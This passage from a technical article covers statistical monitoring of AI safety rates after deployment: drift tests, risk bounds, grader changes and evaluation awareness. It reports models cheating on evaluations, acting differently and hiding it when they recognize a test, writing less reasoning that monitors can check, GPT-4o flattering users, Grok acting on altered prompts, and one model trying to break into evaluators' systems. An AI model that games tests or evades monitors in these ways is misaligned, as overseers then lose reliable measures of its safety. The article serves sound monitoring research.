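|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 month | 6 days |
| 5.7 | 1 year | 16 days |
| 8.9 | 10 years | 28 days |

### A slow decline counts as drift

The main objection to using a drift model for safety is that it can fail to flag a gradual decline. Suppose the unsafe rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 days, and the team has assumed a daily drift of 0.1 percentage points. Treating the whole climb as drift adds only 4 to the total that DeCAFS minimizes, while a jump would add a penalty of 11.8, so DeCAFS reports no changepoint. That result is correct because nothing abrupt happened, but the AI model has become three times as likely to do something unsafe.

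The answer is to run a second test that ignores the path and checks only whether the rate is above a limit fixed in advance. If the limit is 2%, the test can keep a score that starts at 1, doubles after each failure and shrinks by a factor of 0.96/0.98 after each clean run. When the chance of failure is exactly 2%, the average factor is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

The score then doesn't grow on average, and at lower rates it tends to shrink. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. The guarantee requires only that each run's chance of failure, given all earlier results, stays at or below 2%. It doesn't require normal errors or any model of drift. The score reaches 20 after about 400 runs, or eight days, if the failure rate is 4%, and after nearly three months if it is 3%.

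The limit has to stay fixed. If the team resets it to the current rate after every release, the rate can climb without ever crossing it.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sets the limit relative to the model's original performance. The method calculates an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment and a lower bound on its risk since then, which is updated as results arrive. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance.

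The basic method assumes that observations are independent and that losses fall within known bounds. It also needs correct labels for at least some of the model's outputs, although the labels can arrive late.

Human labels are expensive. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, describes a successor that needs fewer of them. In its simulated example, a language model checks 100 conversations a week for hallucinations (invented facts), and people review 20 of those conversations. The method uses the 20 reviews to correct the average error in the language model's judgments.

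With a constant hallucination rate of 28% and a limit of 30%, this monitor raised no alarms in 50 weeks, while separate weekly tests raised four. In a second simulation, the rate began climbing after week 15 and passed the limit in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm only in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even though glide had set the confidence level at 70%, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm.

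Much of the delay comes from averaging all results since the start, so early good weeks hide later bad ones. The score in the previous example has the same weakness. After 100 days at a failure rate of 1%, it would be so close to zero that a rise to 4% would take about six months to trigger an alarm. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as Page's rule does, removes this delay. The team then controls the average run length instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

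Human review of 20 conversations a week is also far too little for rare failures. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, reviewers would see one every five weeks on average.

### New graders and new tests

A new grader can easily change a low measured rate. If 1% of runs are unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, the measured rate is 1.9%. A grader that catches the same 90% but wrongly flags only 0.2% of safe runs would lower the measured rate to 1.1%, a fall of about 40% with no change in the model.

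Graders do change in practice. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports using a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute revised its grader several times to reduce false positives, and it describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the grader may still miss cases. The US standards agency NIST similarly says that its cheating figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

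Measured cheating rates on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, vary widely between audits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, and cites earlier audits that found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits also covered different models and used different denominators, so differences between graders explain only part of the gap.

A model can also become harder to grade. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating. If a grader relies on written reasoning, a model that writes less of it may appear to have improved. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

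The choice of tests matters just as much. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would get the same score, and replacing one of those two with a scenario in which it never cheats would halve its score.

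Very low averages are hard to compare even when the scenarios stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Telling those rates apart with 80% power would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and such repeats may provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

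Small changes in prompt wording can also change a rate. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks, and the strictest warning against cheating lowered the share of runs in which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but with only 23 runs per model and prompt, chance could explain some of those increases.

### Models that recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. If a model behaves differently when it does, the measured rate is

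share of runs recognized × rate when aware + share not recognized × rate when unaware

The share of cases in which models consider that they might be in an evaluation appears to be rising. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, which found signs inside the model that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

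An increase of that size might barely affect a safety rate. If a model does something unsafe in 2% of runs when unaware and 0.5% when aware, a rise in awareness from 36% to 43% lowers the measured rate only from 1.46% to 1.36%.

A much larger shift can occur when a new model starts to act on what it recognizes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that offered an obvious chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

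| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A monitor with the line in its prompt would have recorded a 46-point fall when the new model arrived, twice as large as the fall without the line. These are tentative results from a few days' work, and the table covers only one environment.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.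 The line in peralice's test mentions agent behavior, so it may have served as a description of what the test measured. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it.

A team therefore can't assume a standard correction. It also can't rely on a model's output to show when the model recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The test software can also affect whether models suspect a test. UK AISI found that its own simulation of a coding agent made models much less likely to consider that they were in one.

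An unchanged reference model won't show whether the monitored model has become aware that it is being tested. A better check is to compare test results with behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. If the measured rate improves in tests but not in real use, the model has probably learned to recognize the tests.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April. The change was abrupt and affected ordinary conversations, so it should have suited a changepoint test.

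The problem was the choice of metric, because none of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. A changepoint test on user approval might even have shown an improvement.

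A direct measure of sycophancy would not have needed many tests. Gray Swan now has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. Before release, the team could detect a ten-point rise from a similar rate with 80% power by running about 270 conversations with each version. After release, it could detect a rise of about eight points by running 50 tests a day for three days, if it tested only for increases and knew the earlier rate precisely.

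### The altered Grok prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok follows a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that the version on the social network X received an altered prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Detecting each episode would have required a different metric. In February, the new instructions told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and only questions on that subject would have revealed the change. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July, it posted antisemitic messages, which a standard test for hateful content should have detected.

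A monitor could have counted replies that raised a subject the user hadn't mentioned, even though nobody would have thought before May to count mentions of South Africa. Suppose such replies were normally 1% of the total, the altered prompt raised them to 11%, and the monitor checked 50 replies an hour. Alerting at five or more in an hour would produce a false alarm about once a year and catch the change within two hours 88% of the time. A daily score would be too slow for an incident like the faulty July update, which xAI said was live for only 16 hours.

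The log-probability test is meant to detect changes such as altered system prompts, and no one has to guess a change's subject to run it. But outsiders can run it only on the API, and these prompt changes affected the version on X. xAI could have run the test on that version, or compared the live prompt with the approved text, which needs no statistics.

### When a missed change costs more than a false alarm

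A safety team may accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous change sooner. The table for Page's rule shows what that choice involves. Suppose the unsafe rate really doubles once a year, each false alarm costs one day of work, and each day before detection does harm equivalent to c days of work. The expected yearly costs are then

- 12 + 6c with a false alarm every month
- 1 + 16c with one every year
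- 0.1 + 28c with one every ten years

The monthly setting gives the smallest total loss when c is above 1.1, and the ten-year setting does when c is below about 0.08. If a day of undetected harm is as bad as 20 false alarms, the loss is 132 days of work a year with the monthly setting and 321 with the yearly one. The threshold of a conventional 5% test doesn't depend on these losses.

These calculations assume that people investigate every alarm with the same care, which becomes less likely as false alarms accumulate. One solution is to start with a response that takes little effort. Xie lists responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. A low threshold could trigger an automatic rerun with a few thousand fresh tests, and the team would suspend the feature only if the rerun was also positive.

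For the most serious failures, the threshold should be a single event. In one of UK AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert, and the institute strengthened its defenses without waiting to see whether the rate had changed.
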